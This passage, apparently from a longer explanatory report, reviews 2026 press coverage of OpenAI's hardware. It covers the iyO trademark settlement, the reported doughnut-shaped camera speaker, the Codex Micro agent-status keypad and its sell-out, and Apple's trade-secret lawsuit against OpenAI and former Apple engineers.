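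OpenAI asked Thompson to alter or dissolve the injunction, but the parties began to settle before she heard the request. On 27 July they told her they had reached an agreement in principle and needed seven days to finish it. 9to5Mac reported in *iyO's trademark lawsuit against OpenAI and Jony Ive paused over settlement talks* (2026) that she paused the case and gave them until 6 August to request a dismissal or report on their progress. If the settlement failed, she would hear OpenAI's motions on 8 September.

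Neither company appears to have announced the terms or confirmed signing them. A dismissal would end the injunction along with the case, although iyO is unlikely to have agreed to one without some protection for its name.

OpenAI has not said what it will call the device. Its lawyers told Thompson in March that the company had adopted a different mark, so it may have chosen a name by then. TechRepublic reported that OpenAI would share the new name later. Smart Pikachu proposed "Dime" for the rumoured earbuds, but that name is unconfirmed. OpenAI is very unlikely to use "io", whatever happened to the settlement, because it has renounced the name under oath.

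## The smart speaker described in press reports

On 20 February 2026, eleven days after Welinder told the court when OpenAI's first device might ship, Stephanie Palazzolo and Qianer Liu of The Information reported that it would be a smart speaker with a camera. Bloomberg added detail on 14 July and 6 August. All three stories relied on sources, and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the descriptions at the time.

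### February: a speaker with a camera

The sourcing in the February story varies by claim. Two people with knowledge of the speaker told The Information that it would probably cost between $200 and $300 and would let people buy things by recognising their faces, much as Apple's Face ID does on an iPhone. Only one of the two said the camera would also take in information about users and their surroundings, such as objects on a nearby table. The claim that more than 200 people at OpenAI were working on a family of devices came from "a person with knowledge of the plans".

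The story also gave February 2027 as the earliest shipping date, according to Reuters' *OpenAI developing AI devices including smart speaker, The Information reports* (2026). This probably isn't independent confirmation of Welinder's date, since The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a $200 to $300 smart speaker* attributed the date to his court filing. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* relayed the story's account of an internal presentation, in which OpenAI told employees that the speaker would observe its users and suggest things that might help them reach their goals, such as going to bed early before a morning meeting. Reportedly, some employees complained that LoveFrom was secretive and slow to revise its designs, and Ive had the final say on almost every design choice. The design may therefore still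 have been changing in February. By late July, according to the source who spoke to Forlini and Herrera, OpenAI had settled it.

### July: a battery and moving parts

Bloomberg published its first description of the device on 14 July, a few days after Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg described a portable speaker without a screen and called it "a new type of home computer for the AI era". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI’s first device will be a portable speaker with a camera* (2026) quotes the main passages.

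The main new details were a rechargeable battery and a set of mechanical parts that move on their own. An owner could take the speaker to the laundry room during chores, to the kitchen for help with cooking, or to a bedroom to play music, and could also leave it plugged in. Bloomberg's sources described the product as a "humanlike" companion that could control household appliances, play audio and respond to messages.

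According to The Next Web, people inside OpenAI call the device a computer built for AI and meant to make busy people more productive, rather than a speaker. The label is useful to OpenAI because shoppers expect to pay more for a computer than for a speaker, but smart speakers already have most of the functions Bloomberg describes.

OpenAI declined to comment on the July report. It did not immediately respond to Fortune either, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote the next day.

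### August: a metal doughnut

The most detailed account came from Bloomberg's Mark Gurman on 6 August, and The Star in Malaysia ran it as *OpenAI’s new device will be hockey puck-sized and cost over US$300* (2026). His sources, who stayed anonymous because the work is confidential, said the speaker would be doughnut-shaped and roughly the size of a hockey puck, which Notebookcheck put at about 7.6 centimetres across. It would have lights, moving parts and a body made of upscale materials such as high-quality metal. People could use it in the hand, on a nightstand or on a kitchen counter.

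OpenAI had discussed a price of $300 to $400. According to Gurman, it still wanted to unveil the device in 2026 and release it in 2027. A representative again declined to comment on product plans.

The article appeared a day after OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss Apple's lawsuit and wrote that it was "building something entirely new and different from anything at Apple". Gurman's sources made much the same point, adding that after an internal investigation following the lawsuit, the company believed the speaker used none of Apple's secrets. One of the higher-rated reader comments under MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Speaker Will Be Hockey Puck-Sized and Cost Over $300* (2026) accused OpenAI of leaking the story to distract from the case.

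Nobody has shown that OpenAI arranged the leak, but the suspicion that it did is a good reason to discount the sources' claims about trade secrets, which rest on the company's investigation of itself. It is a weaker reason to doubt the reported doughnut shape. People working on the speaker would know what it looks like, and a false description would embarrass them as soon as OpenAI showed the device.

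OpenAI had not released a picture of the speaker when these reports appeared, so the images published with them are outsiders' guesses. Tom's Guide's *Forget the HomePod*, for example, credited its February picture of a smart speaker to an AI image generator. These images are not evidence of the real design, especially those published before the press learned of the doughnut shape in August.

### How the speaker would work

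OpenAI wants talking to its speaker to be more like a phone call than using a traditional smart speaker, such as the original Amazon Echo, which waits for a wake word, answers a request and goes back to waiting. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker*, the device will run a more advanced version of GPT-Live, the model behind the voice mode OpenAI had recently added to ChatGPT. GPT-Live can listen while it talks and take in new information mid-conversation. For example, a cook could interrupt a recipe to say there were no eggs and get a different recipe without starting again.

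This is less of an advantage over Amazon and Google than it once was, because both have added newer AI to their speakers. In June 2026 Google released a speaker designed for its Gemini models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that reviewers liked its more natural conversation but found that it did not respond to some questions and could get confused. OpenAI's speaker could have the same problems, since a device with a good conversational model can still fail to pick up a question in a noisy room.

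The basic Echo and Apple's HomePod mini also lack a screen, though MacRumors pointed out that the HomePod mini has a cord and is hard to move around.

The speaker would differ from ChatGPT's voice mode on a phone mostly in its hardware. To show ChatGPT something in the room, a phone user has to pick up the phone, open the app and point the camera. The speaker would already be in the room, with a camera and other sensors sending visual information to the model, so someone could ask about an object on the table without describing it or needing a free hand.

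Bloomberg's August article does not specify whether the camera would run all the time. Continuous video would quickly drain the battery of such a small device, so the camera may have to run only at certain moments, at least when the speaker is unplugged.

The lights and moving parts would serve some of the functions of a screen. According to Gurman's sources, the lights would show when the speaker is listening, and the movement would help show when it is responding. OpenAI also hopes the movement will give users what Bloomberg in July called "a sense that it is alive". The August article does not describe which parts move or how.

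Quiroz-Gutierrez offered ElliQ, which Intuition Robotics released in 2022, as the closest existing match to Bloomberg's description. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp, has moving parts and starts conversations with older people several times a day by telling jokes or asking questions. It adapts to its owner over time and can keep track of appointments and heart rate. Older people may welcome its company, but OpenAI reportedly has busy people in mind, and they may have less patience for a device that speaks first.

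OpenAI's speaker would also learn about its owner from personal information such as emails and from what its sensors pick up. To make the bedtime suggestion, it would need access to the owner's email or calendar to find the early meeting, and some way of telling that the owner was still up. It would then have to speak without being asked.

That is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise in November 2025 that the device would bring users peace instead of more stress (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A few well-timed suggestions might do that, but badly timed ones would be worse than a phone notification, which people can silence and read later. One MacRumors reader asked, "Paying $300 for a robot to tell me to go to bed?" in a comment that got 52 votes.

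### Price and other conflicts

The Information and Bloomberg both report that OpenAI's first device is a smart speaker with a camera, that it is part of a planned family of products, and that customers will not get it before 2027. The two outlets probably had different sources and, if so, their agreement supports these points. Bloomberg's August article is weaker support for its July one because both may rely on the same sources.

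The description also matches Tan's sworn statement about the prototype and most of what Altman told his staff in May 2025. Only "pocket-sized" is a loose match, because a hockey puck would fit in a coat pocket, but Bloomberg described a product for carrying between rooms.

The two outlets reported different price ranges, $200 to $300 in February and $300 to $400 in August. Between those reports, BGR's *OpenAI's First Device Might Have Been Revealed* combined Bloomberg's July description with the February price, and noted that the speaker might avoid the rise in computer prices caused by expensive memory chips.

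More expensive memory or the metal body could explain the higher range, but neither Bloomberg nor The Information gave a reason for the difference. OpenAI may also have been considering several prices from the start. The August figure is the better guide because it is newer and the design was further along by then, but OpenAI has only "discussed" that price and can still change it.

Either price range is high for a smart speaker. Gurman noted that $300 to $400 is more than most smart speakers cost and less than a standard iPhone, and Outlook Business' *Donut-Shaped and AI-Powered* put the price well above that of mainstream Alexa and Google Nest devices. OpenAI had said publicly since May 2025 that it was building hardware with Ive, but it had not confirmed that the hardware was a speaker. Outlook Business therefore went slightly too far in writing that OpenAI had not officially confirmed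 the device's existence.

The Information's two sources described face recognition as a way to approve purchases, but Gurman's August article covers the camera without mentioning faces or shopping. OpenAI may have dropped the feature, or his sources may not have brought it up.

### An Alexa rival or an iPhone rival

Altman had invited comparison with the iPhone, and many writers thought a speaker fell short of it. Wallace (2026) made the point in his headline on the Apple news site Cult of Mac, *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater than an iPhone killer*. PhoneArena instead presented the speaker as part of OpenAI's plan to take on the smartphone market.

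Bloomberg's reporting supports both readings, because they are about different products. Gurman wrote that OpenAI hopes "someday" to offer something that could replace the smartphone, and that the speaker is a way to ease into the market. Wallace is right about the first device. It has no screen and is designed for the home, so it can't do most of what people use an iPhone for, and the people who described it to Bloomberg did not claim that it could.

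Gizmodo's *OpenAI Might Be Making a Smart Speaker That No One Asked for* doubted that the speaker would improve on Alexa. Amazon's Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen and a camera, can already identify objects that people hold up to it. Gizmodo also gave OpenAI "zero points" for originality on shopping. Owners of Amazon's speakers can already shop by voice and approve purchases with a spoken passcode.

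These comparisons are fair for the features in the February report. They are less damaging to the product Bloomberg described in July, whose main selling points are fluid conversation and unprompted suggestions. Those features depend on how well OpenAI's models work in a real home, which nobody outside the company has been able to test.

Victor Tangermann of the science and technology site Futurism was harsher. In *OpenAI’s Hardware Device Just Leaked, and You Will Cringe*, he argued that the speaker lacked a clear feature to distinguish it from a phone, which can already run every major chatbot. He pointed to the poor record of AI gadgets, including pins and pendants that people disliked, and to Amazon's AI-powered Alexa, which he said had launched "barely half-working" and made little difference to the market.

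The best reply to Tangermann's argument is that a phone is in a pocket or face down on a table much of the time, where its camera can't see the room. People can also use a speaker when their hands are covered in flour. That convenience is real, but the argument is still strong because a phone costs its owner nothing extra, so OpenAI has to persuade people that the convenience is worth $300 or more.

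His claim that technical problems had pushed the first release from 2025 to 2026 is less well supported, because in May 2025 Altman's private target was already the end of 2026.

The doughnut shape divided people too. TechSpot compared it to a haemorrhoid cushion, but M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, liked it. In *OpenAI’s Device All About the 'O'?*, he described a device that "requires no handle because it is a handle". He had already guessed that OpenAI would make a voice-first speaker without a screen, which may have inclined him to favour the design. His reading fits Gurman's report that OpenAI wants people to be able to carry the speaker with one hand.

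### A camera in the home

Privacy was the most serious worry about the speaker. A camera that can see the room, connected to a model that also reads its owner's email, would give OpenAI a much fuller record of the owner's private life than the kitchen microphones people are used to. A MacRumors reader called it "a tough sell" to add full-time visual tracking at home to the audio tracking people already have. Gizmodo asked whether people would trust OpenAI with their faces and a view of their rooms.

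Tangermann cited the recent backlash against Ring, Amazon's home security company, which ran a Super Bowl advertisement in February for a function that searches camera feeds across a neighbourhood. Critics called it "Orwellian", and some customers reportedly disconnected or destroyed their cameras. These customers had already chosen to buy a camera, which suggests that buyers can quickly withdraw their consent when a company finds a new use for the pictures.

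OpenAI appears to have considered the problem. Gurman presented the speaker as an easier start than smart glasses, which have raised privacy concerns. A speaker at home reduces those concerns because it mostly films the person who bought it rather than strangers in the street, but it would also film visitors, children and housemates who have not agreed to it.

The lights would help if they also showed when the camera was on, but Gurman's sources linked them only to listening. His August article does not mention a camera shutter, or explain whether video would leave the device and how long OpenAI would keep it. Knowing these details would do more to settle the argument than knowing more about the speaker's shape.

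Gizmodo, though otherwise scornful, thought the best case for the camera was helping blind people and people with low vision identify things. These users might accept more intrusion than other buyers because they would get more in return.

One 9to5Mac reader had a different concern, that people would go out in public with devices talking loudly to them. Bloomberg's examples are all set in the home, so this concern applies more to the mobile products OpenAI may make later.

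### The case for OpenAI's own hardware

The speaker's supporters can accept much of this criticism and still argue that OpenAI needs to make a device, partly because Apple and Google decide when a phone app may use the microphone and camera in the background. An assistant that is always ready and sometimes speaks first is difficult to build under another company's rules, and OpenAI would set the rules on its own speaker.

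Money is another reason. Tangermann noted that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and had turned to advertising, which Altman once called a "last resort". OpenAI had also filed in June to sell shares to the public, and Quiroz-Gutierrez thought the device could "supercharge" its prospects. Selling the 100 million units Altman spoke of at $300 to $400 each would bring in $30 billion to $40 billion before costs.

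That is a very optimistic number for a first speaker. Tom's Guide expected OpenAI to have a hard time competing with Apple, Meta and Google, and The Next Web questioned whether anyone would buy the device in *OpenAI’s first gadget is a $300 doughnut-shaped speaker that moves*. Amazon and Google can afford to sell speakers cheaply because they make their money elsewhere. OpenAI could in principle subsidize its speaker with ChatGPT subscriptions, but a price above $300 suggests that it does not plan to, or that the parts cost too much. Gurman's article does not specify whether owners would also need a paid ChatGPT plan.

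Even a successful speaker would give OpenAI only part of the independence it wants from Apple and Google. Away from home, its customers would still use ChatGPT on iPhones and Android phones, under those companies' terms.

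## The Codex Micro keypad, the product that went on sale

OpenAI began taking orders for the Codex Micro on 15 July 2026, the day after Bloomberg first described the speaker. The Codex Micro is a palm-sized keypad that sits beside a programmer's ordinary keyboard and costs $230. OpenAI made it in a limited run with Work Louder, a small company known for customisable keyboards, and sold it through Supply Co., OpenAI's online merchandise store. It was the first hardware to carry OpenAI's name.

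The keypad is for people who run several Codex agents at once. They spend much of their time checking which have finished, which are stuck and which are waiting for permission. The ChatGPT desktop app shows this in a sidebar, but *Codex Micro* (2026), a blog analysis for developers, points out that programmers have to be looking at the sidebar to notice a change.

### What each control does

Six translucent keys, which OpenAI calls Agent Keys, show the state of up to six agents. The programmer links each key to one Codex conversation, and the key changes colour with the agent's progress. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's first hardware device is an RGB macropod* (2026) lists the colours: white for idle, blue for thinking, green for an unread message, peach for a question and red for an error. Other outlets described the peach as amber, orange or pink. The sides of the keypad also glow, so a programmer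 can notice a change out of the corner of their eye.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI's first branded hardware is... a light-up keyboard?* (2026) reports that tapping a lit key brings up its thread on the screen. According to the blog analysis, one tap selects the agent and a double tap brings it to the front.

The Command Keys are shortcuts for common actions, such as accepting or rejecting an agent's request, starting a chat and sending a prompt. Users can give them other functions and swap in keycaps with matching icons. Holding down one of the keys turns on the computer's microphone for voice input, because the keypad has no microphone of its own, according to New Atlas' *OpenAI launches Codex Micro hardware for AI coding*.

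The dial sets the reasoning level, which is roughly how much time and computing power an agent spends thinking about a task. A programmer might turn it down for a quick fix and up for a difficult design decision.

Each of the joystick's four directions starts a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for Codex. By default, pushing it up starts a review of a proposed code change, right starts debugging, and down starts refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). Left is free for a skill the user chooses. Clicking the joystick opens a ring-shaped menu with more options. A touch sensor runs along the top edge, but OpenAI's product page does not explain what it does in Codex.

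The keypad connects to a Mac or Windows computer by Bluetooth or cable and works through the ChatGPT desktop app. It does not connect directly to the command-line version of Codex. Programmers who prefer that version can move a thread from it into the app, or use the keypad for ordinary shortcuts without the status lights.

### Thirteen keys

The keypad has 13 mechanical keys, plus a touch sensor, a dial and a joystick, according to the specifications on OpenAI's product page, *Codex Micro* (2026).

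Press reports disagreed on the number of keys. Beschizza (2026), in *A tiny keypad for chatting with chatbots*, counted 16 switches in a four-by-four grid. In Fortune, *OpenAI's first hardware device debuted at $230* (Forlini, 2026) described a 12-key pad. New Atlas correctly reported 13 keys but guessed that the joystick was the thirteenth, which the specifications rule out.

The layout probably explains the confusion over the number of keys. A four-by-four grid has 16 positions, and the dial and joystick take up one each, leaving 14. OpenAI's spare keycaps include a double-width one, so one key presumably covers two positions. That makes 13 keys, six of which are Agent Keys. Beschizza seems to have counted positions, and Forlini may have left out the wide key.

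### An example with three agents

Suppose a programmer has asked one agent to reorganise the code that handles logins, a second to write tests and a third to update the documentation. Three keys on the pad turn blue, and the programmer works on something else. After a while the documentation key turns green, which can wait. Then the login key turns peach, because that agent needs permission to make a change.

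The programmer taps the peach key, and the thread opens on the computer. The keypad has no display, so the programmer has to read the proposed change on the screen before pressing accept or reject. If the change looks wrong, the programmer can reject it, turn the dial up, hold down the voice key and explain the problem. The agent goes back to work, and its key turns blue again.

OpenAI's demonstration video, *Introducing the Codex Micro* (2026), shows GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's newest model, building a word game while the user dictates, switches tasks and answers permission requests from the keypad.

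Programmers can already do all of this with a mouse or ordinary keyboard shortcuts, so the keypad saves them a few seconds at a time and some switching between windows. Axios' *OpenAI launches a keypad for AI agents* raised the concern that a dedicated approval key would make it easy to grant an agent access by accident. This seems fair, since the product encourages people to jump quickly between threads and they could approve a request in the wrong one. Anyone who shares the concern can give the key another function.

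### How much was new

Very little of the hardware was new. Work Louder already sold a keypad called the Creator Micro 2, which has the same 13 switches, dial, joystick and touch sensor. OpenAI's product page even lists a "Creator Micro" among the contents of the box. Work Louder had made a custom keypad for the design-software company Figma in much the same way, according to DesignWanted's *How does a digital company do industrial design?*

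Tom's Hardware called the Codex Micro "just a reskin" and showed that it was priced about the same as a Creator Micro 2 ($174) plus a set of icon keycaps (about $50), or roughly $224 in total. By that comparison, OpenAI charged almost nothing for its name or the Codex features.

The main addition was the set of frosted keys, which showed live information from Codex. A typical macro pad (a small programmable keypad) only sends commands to the computer, but the Codex Micro also receives the status of each agent from the ChatGPT app. According to the blog analysis, a generic pad costing £20 to £30 could copy the shortcuts but not the status lights.

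That advantage was smaller than it looked. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *Codex键盘首批体验* (2026) that it had already shown readers how to get the same functions from a Stream Deck, another programmable keypad. By late July Work Louder was selling its own version with the Codex integration but without OpenAI's branding. Logitech has since released the MX Keypad for developers, and users have written plug-ins for it that work with Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's rival product.

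The keypad's keys are programmable, so a determined user could set them up for another company's software and lose only the lights. This weakens a theory about OpenAI's motives in *OpenAI überrascht mit erster eigener Hardware* (Nicolas, 2026), which suggested that developers who arranged their work around Codex and its keypad would turn to Claude Code less often, though that may be true of some.

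### An idea from the merchandise team

Ive, LoveFrom and the io team appear to have had no part in the keypad. Forlini reported that the idea came from OpenAI's merchandise team and that the project was "completely separate" from the companion device.

Supply Co. began as a private shop where employees could get company clothing and gifts. OpenAI briefly opened it to the public in December 2025 to mark its tenth anniversary, and people on social media mocked the hoodies and tote bags as "tasteslop" and "nerd merch". Mike Di Genova, a co-founder of Work Louder, told Forlini that the mockery made the team want to "step up their merch game". OpenAI contacted him later that month about a product for developers. The two companies agreed on the concept within a few months, and OpenAI placed a large order.

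DesignWanted found the timing odd, because OpenAI's head of applications had reportedly told staff weeks before the release not to get distracted by "side quests". But a merchandise team had started the project months earlier, and Work Louder already had a finished product to adapt, so the keypad probably took few people away from other work.

By 1 July, OpenAI had released a teaser video giving the keypad's sale date as 15 July, according to Design Compass' *OpenAI, Codex dedicated mini keyboard* (2026). Apple filed its trade-secret lawsuit five days before the keypad went on sale, so the keypad was not a response to the lawsuit.

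### Sold out in about 12 hours

OpenAI unveiled the keypad about two weeks before anyone could order it. It released a teaser and showed the device at the AI Engineer World's Fair, an industry conference, where Dominik Kundel, speaking for OpenAI, called it a keyboard "designed to supercharge people's Codex usage", according to *OpenAI Expands Into Developer Hardware With Codex Micro Keyboard*.

Orders opened on 15 July, and Forlini reported that the keypad sold out in about 12 hours. 爱范儿 reported under 14 hours, and eWeek's *OpenAI's First Hardware, the Codex Micro Keyboard, Is Already Out of Stock* (2026) reported less than 24. Di Genova had expected the stock to last at least a month.

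The fast sell-out is hard to interpret because neither company would disclose how many units there were. Di Genova said only that the stock was limited but that OpenAI "purchased a lot". OpenAI had announced that more than 5 million people used Codex every week. If one in every thousand of those users bought a keypad, a run of 5,000 would have sold out, for total sales of $1.15 million. A run of 50,000 would have needed one in a hundred and brought in $11.5 million. Selling 50,000 would suggest real demand for this kind of product, while 5,000 would be a good day's sales for a merchandise shop.

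Resale prices attracted more attention than the sell-out. Fortune's headline used one eBay seller's asking price of $1,850, about eight times the original price, which Forlini thought the seller was unlikely to get. The highest completed sale was $1,250, for a keypad listed on 16 July. Over the next week keypads sold for around $800 to $1,000, and by 27 July they were selling for about $450, roughly double the original price.

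The early prices are also odd because buyers did not have their keypads yet. OpenAI was taking preorders, and its product page gave an estimated shipping date of 24 July, as KNTS noted in *OpenAI launches $230 Codex Micro to control AI agents*. Whoever paid $1,250 for the one listed on 16 July was probably buying someone else's preorder.

Even $450 is a lot when Work Louder sells a version with the same integration. The two keypads differ mostly in OpenAI's branding, which supports Forlini's view that people were buying the keypad as a collectible. The resale market is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's fame among programmers than of how useful they find the product.

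### Deliveries and first impressions

爱范儿 reported that the first American buyers had begun receiving their keypads by 26 July, less than a month after the unveiling, so OpenAI roughly kept to its estimate. OpenAI's announcement had jokingly urged people to get one "before stock returns 410", the code a web server sends when a page is permanently gone. By 27 July, Forlini was reporting that OpenAI had no plans to restock.

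Soon after orders opened, and well before people could try the keypad, TechRadar's *What is the Codex Micro?* described the reaction of programmers on Reddit as "roundly negative". One wrote that it "honestly feels like a prank and not a real product", and others said they could build something similar for a tenth of the price. TechRadar found hardly any posts from people who intended to buy one, although by then the keypad had sold out. The critics were probably not typical of Codex users, or else the run was small enough for a few enthusiasts to buy all of it.

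Critics objected to more than the price. In Aftermath's *OpenAI's Expensive Macropad Feels Engineered To Piss Me Off Specifically*, a writer who solders and programs small keyboards as a hobby called the keypad "tacky, annoying, overpriced and frankly laughable". The writer, who had not tested the device, was giving an opinion about taste and about what custom keyboards are for.

爱范儿 collected users' first posts about the keypad and summed them up as expensive but fun. Users liked the feel and sound of the keys, and some compared the packaging and finish to Apple's. They also found switching between agents easier than with a mouse and keyboard. One buyer claimed to have felt an "AGI moment" for the first time, a sense that human-level AI had arrived.

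One buyer posted that his joystick was not working properly. He had assigned a function to each direction, but whichever way he pushed it, Codex displayed a message that the down command was not set up. Engineers from OpenAI and Work Louder replied and asked for logs. Another commenter claimed that faulty joysticks were common in Work Louder's products. These two reports are not enough to judge how reliable the keypad is.

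These impressions are better evidence than the reactions on Reddit, though they come from people who rushed to spend $230 and posted in the first few days, when most new gadgets are fun. They support the claim that Work Louder built the keypad well, but they cannot show whether it still saves a programmer time after several months.

### Does it count as OpenAI's first device?

The keypad more than fulfils a literal reading of Lehane's January forecast. By the end of July, OpenAI had shown a device under its own name, sold it and begun delivering it. Many outlets correctly called it OpenAI's first hardware product.

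PYMNTS's *OpenAI's First Hardware Is a Keyboard, Not a Companion* made a stronger case for taking the keypad seriously, arguing that the first commercially viable AI hardware might be a tool for developers. Humane's AI Pin and the Rabbit R1, a handheld AI assistant, required people to adopt a new kind of device, whereas the keypad helps programmers with work they already do. This explains well why someone might find the keypad useful. It is less convincing on commercial viability, because OpenAI sold one batch of unknown size and did not plan another. PYMNTS counts the R1 as a failure even though Rabbit sold 100,000 of them, and the keypad may well have sold fewer.

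One argument against counting the keypad is that Lehane and his interviewer were plainly talking about the project with Ive. He would hardly have listed a limited-edition item from the merchandise shop among OpenAI's big plans for the year. OpenAI had first contacted Work Louder only the month before, so he may not have known about the keypad.

Welinder's sworn date of February 2027 is harder to reconcile with the keypad's release. If he meant the keypad when he referred to the first device, his statement turned out to be wrong by seven months. OpenAI could not easily claim that the keypad fulfilled Lehane's forecast without undermining what it had told a judge.

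OpenAI does not seem to have presented the keypad as its planned consumer device. It told TechCrunch by email that the keypad was a limited-run collaboration. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випускає клавіатуру для Codex*, took this as a sign that the keypad was a novelty rather than a mass-market product. Axios, whose reporter had conducted the January interview, wrote that the keypad was "not the consumer hardware device slated to come out this year".

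The Codex Micro is OpenAI's first branded hardware, but it is not the device Lehane was talking about, so its release did not settle whether his forecast was right. Some people still judged the larger project by it. One reader joked in a comment under Nicolas's article that the keypad was all that remained, for now, of the hyped announcement.

The keypad may still have been useful practice. DesignWanted saw it as a cheap way for OpenAI to learn how to make, ship and support a physical product. Forlini called it a "testing ground" for hardware and voice, and reported that OpenAI staff regularly discuss users' feedback in a chat channel that includes Di Genova. But Work Louder had already designed the basic hardware, and it handled the manufacturing, so OpenAI probably learned more about taking orders and dealing with customers than about production. The keypad also has no microphone, camera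 or motor, the parts that would make the reported speaker difficult to build.

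## Apple's trade-secret lawsuit

On 10 July 2026, five days before orders for the keypad opened, Apple sued OpenAI in federal court in San Jose, California, and accused it of building its hardware business on stolen secrets. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, io Products and two former Apple employees: Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer.

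Ive is not a defendant, although he co-founded io and leads the design of the companion device. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* that the suit implies his involvement through io, but none of the conduct she describes is his.

According to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*, Apple brought two claims for breach of contract and four under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law that lets companies sue over stolen secrets. The contract claims concern the intellectual-property agreements that Tan and Liu made with Apple. Apple wants preliminary and permanent injunctions, the return of its information, the preservation of electronic evidence, damages and a jury trial. The lawsuit does not challenge the separate agreement that puts ChatGPT inside Siri.

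### What Apple alleges

Liu was an electrical engineer at Apple for eight years and joined OpenAI in January 2026. Apple says he kept a work laptop, did not respond to requests for an exit interview, and then discovered that a flaw in Apple's login system still let him into its network. He wrote to Alyssa Peng, a colleague who was still at Apple, "LOL, I found out I can access" the network storage. He allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a collection of more than 1,000 pages and a presentation on making and testing a type of circuit board.

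According to Apple, Peng kept passing Liu information about Apple's projects after he left the company. Liu allegedly told her which confidential material to study for her own interview at OpenAI and helped her copy files without alerting Apple's security team. She joined OpenAI about four months after he did, and Apple did not sue her.

The allegations against Tan are mostly about recruiting. Apple says he used its internal code names in job interviews to draw out information, and that OpenAI asked candidates to bring "actual parts", prototypes and design files for "show and tell" sessions. The parts included batteries, main logic boards and systems-in-package (modules that combine several chips). One Apple employee said he "didn't even know we could take those from the office".

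Apple also alleges that Tan coached OpenAI's recruits on how to leave Apple. It says that before his own departure he obtained a document on its security procedures for people who resign, and that the recruits used it to get past those checks. He allegedly told them not to reveal that they were going to OpenAI, so that they could stay at Apple as long as possible.

Apple alleges that someone at OpenAI asked an Apple supplier to use a secret metal-finishing technique and misled the supplier into believing that Apple had agreed. Legal specialists who spoke to Business Insider saw the supply chain as OpenAI's real exposure, according to The Next Web's *Apple's lawsuit is already hurting OpenAI, long before a verdict*. Their view makes sense because this allegation has the most direct connection to a physical product.

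Apple supports its detailed claims about Liu and Tan by quoting messages sent on its own devices. Its claim that OpenAI as a company ran "a coordinated pattern of misconduct" is much broader. Apple says it has found only the "tip of the iceberg" because it cannot search OpenAI's equipment. That may be true, but it is not evidence of what a search would find.

More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, but that alone does little to help Apple's case. California does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, and its courts largely reject the theory that someone in a similar new job will inevitably use a former employer's secrets. Apple therefore has to prove specific acts. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, thought at least some of the alleged conduct was legal, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *OpenAI preps for what could be another bitter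 battle* (2026). Telling a recruit to keep quiet about a new job may well be an example, but downloading a former employer's files is much harder to defend.

### OpenAI's published reply

On the day Apple sued, OpenAI said it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", as Herrera (2026) reported in *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive’s io Products firm*. On 3 August OpenAI published a longer reply, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), which calls the suit "careless, aggressive and oddly personal" and says that Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. OpenAI attached two sets of documents, which are more useful than the statement.

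The first is a series of messages between Liu and Apple employees from 22 January, his last day at Apple, to 5 March 2026. In them, former colleagues kept asking him technical questions about Apple's work, and he answered. In February, one wrote, "Just in case you don't have enough work, I need some help." In March, Liu told two of them which folder to look in and whom to contact. Another participant called this "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread.

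The messages support OpenAI's argument that Apple's own staff drew Liu back into Apple's business. OpenAI also says that Apple often fails to shut off departing employees' access to its systems, which could explain how Liu got in. Neither argument explains why he allegedly downloaded dozens of files and coached Peng.

The second set is emails about whether Apple had tried to raise the matter before suing. Apple had claimed it contacted OpenAI in February and got no response. The emails show that on 23 February Gabriel Gross, an outside lawyer for Apple, wrote to Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel. Minutes later Gross sent Chang a second email, thanking him for a phone call they had never had. Gross had meant that email for a former Apple employee named Wang. That evening Chang complained to Apple's in-house lawyers that Gross was "lying", and Gross apologised the next day.

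OpenAI is right that Apple's lawyer mishandled the contact, but it overstates what is in the emails. In its reply, OpenAI claims Apple told it that they were "resolving any issues". In Gross's email, those words describe Wang's offer to cooperate with Apple, so they were not an assurance that Apple had no further complaint. Chang could also see from the subject line of the first email that Apple believed former employees at OpenAI had kept its confidential information. He never addresses that point in the emails OpenAI published.

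### From Apple's request to the October order

Also on 3 August, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the defendants from accessing, using or disclosing its trade secrets until the case ended, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). It also asked for expedited discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence, so that it could get some documents and sworn interviews early.

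Two days later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argued that Tan had followed normal recruiting standards and that Liu had been trying to help a former colleague, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). Apple replied on 19 August that discovery would answer these points.

OpenAI filed its opposition to the injunction on 31 August. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* quotes OpenAI's argument that the dispute was "a mess of Apple's own making" and that Apple could not blame others for "its own sloppy procedures". This argument is legally relevant because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. If Apple routinely left former employees with access to its files, some of its claims would be weaker.

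The same day, Apple told the court that OpenAI was destroying evidence. It said an early inspection of Liu's laptop had produced "shocking evidence" (9to5Mac, *Apple reveals ‘shocking evidence’ from ex-employee’s MacBook in OpenAI suit*).

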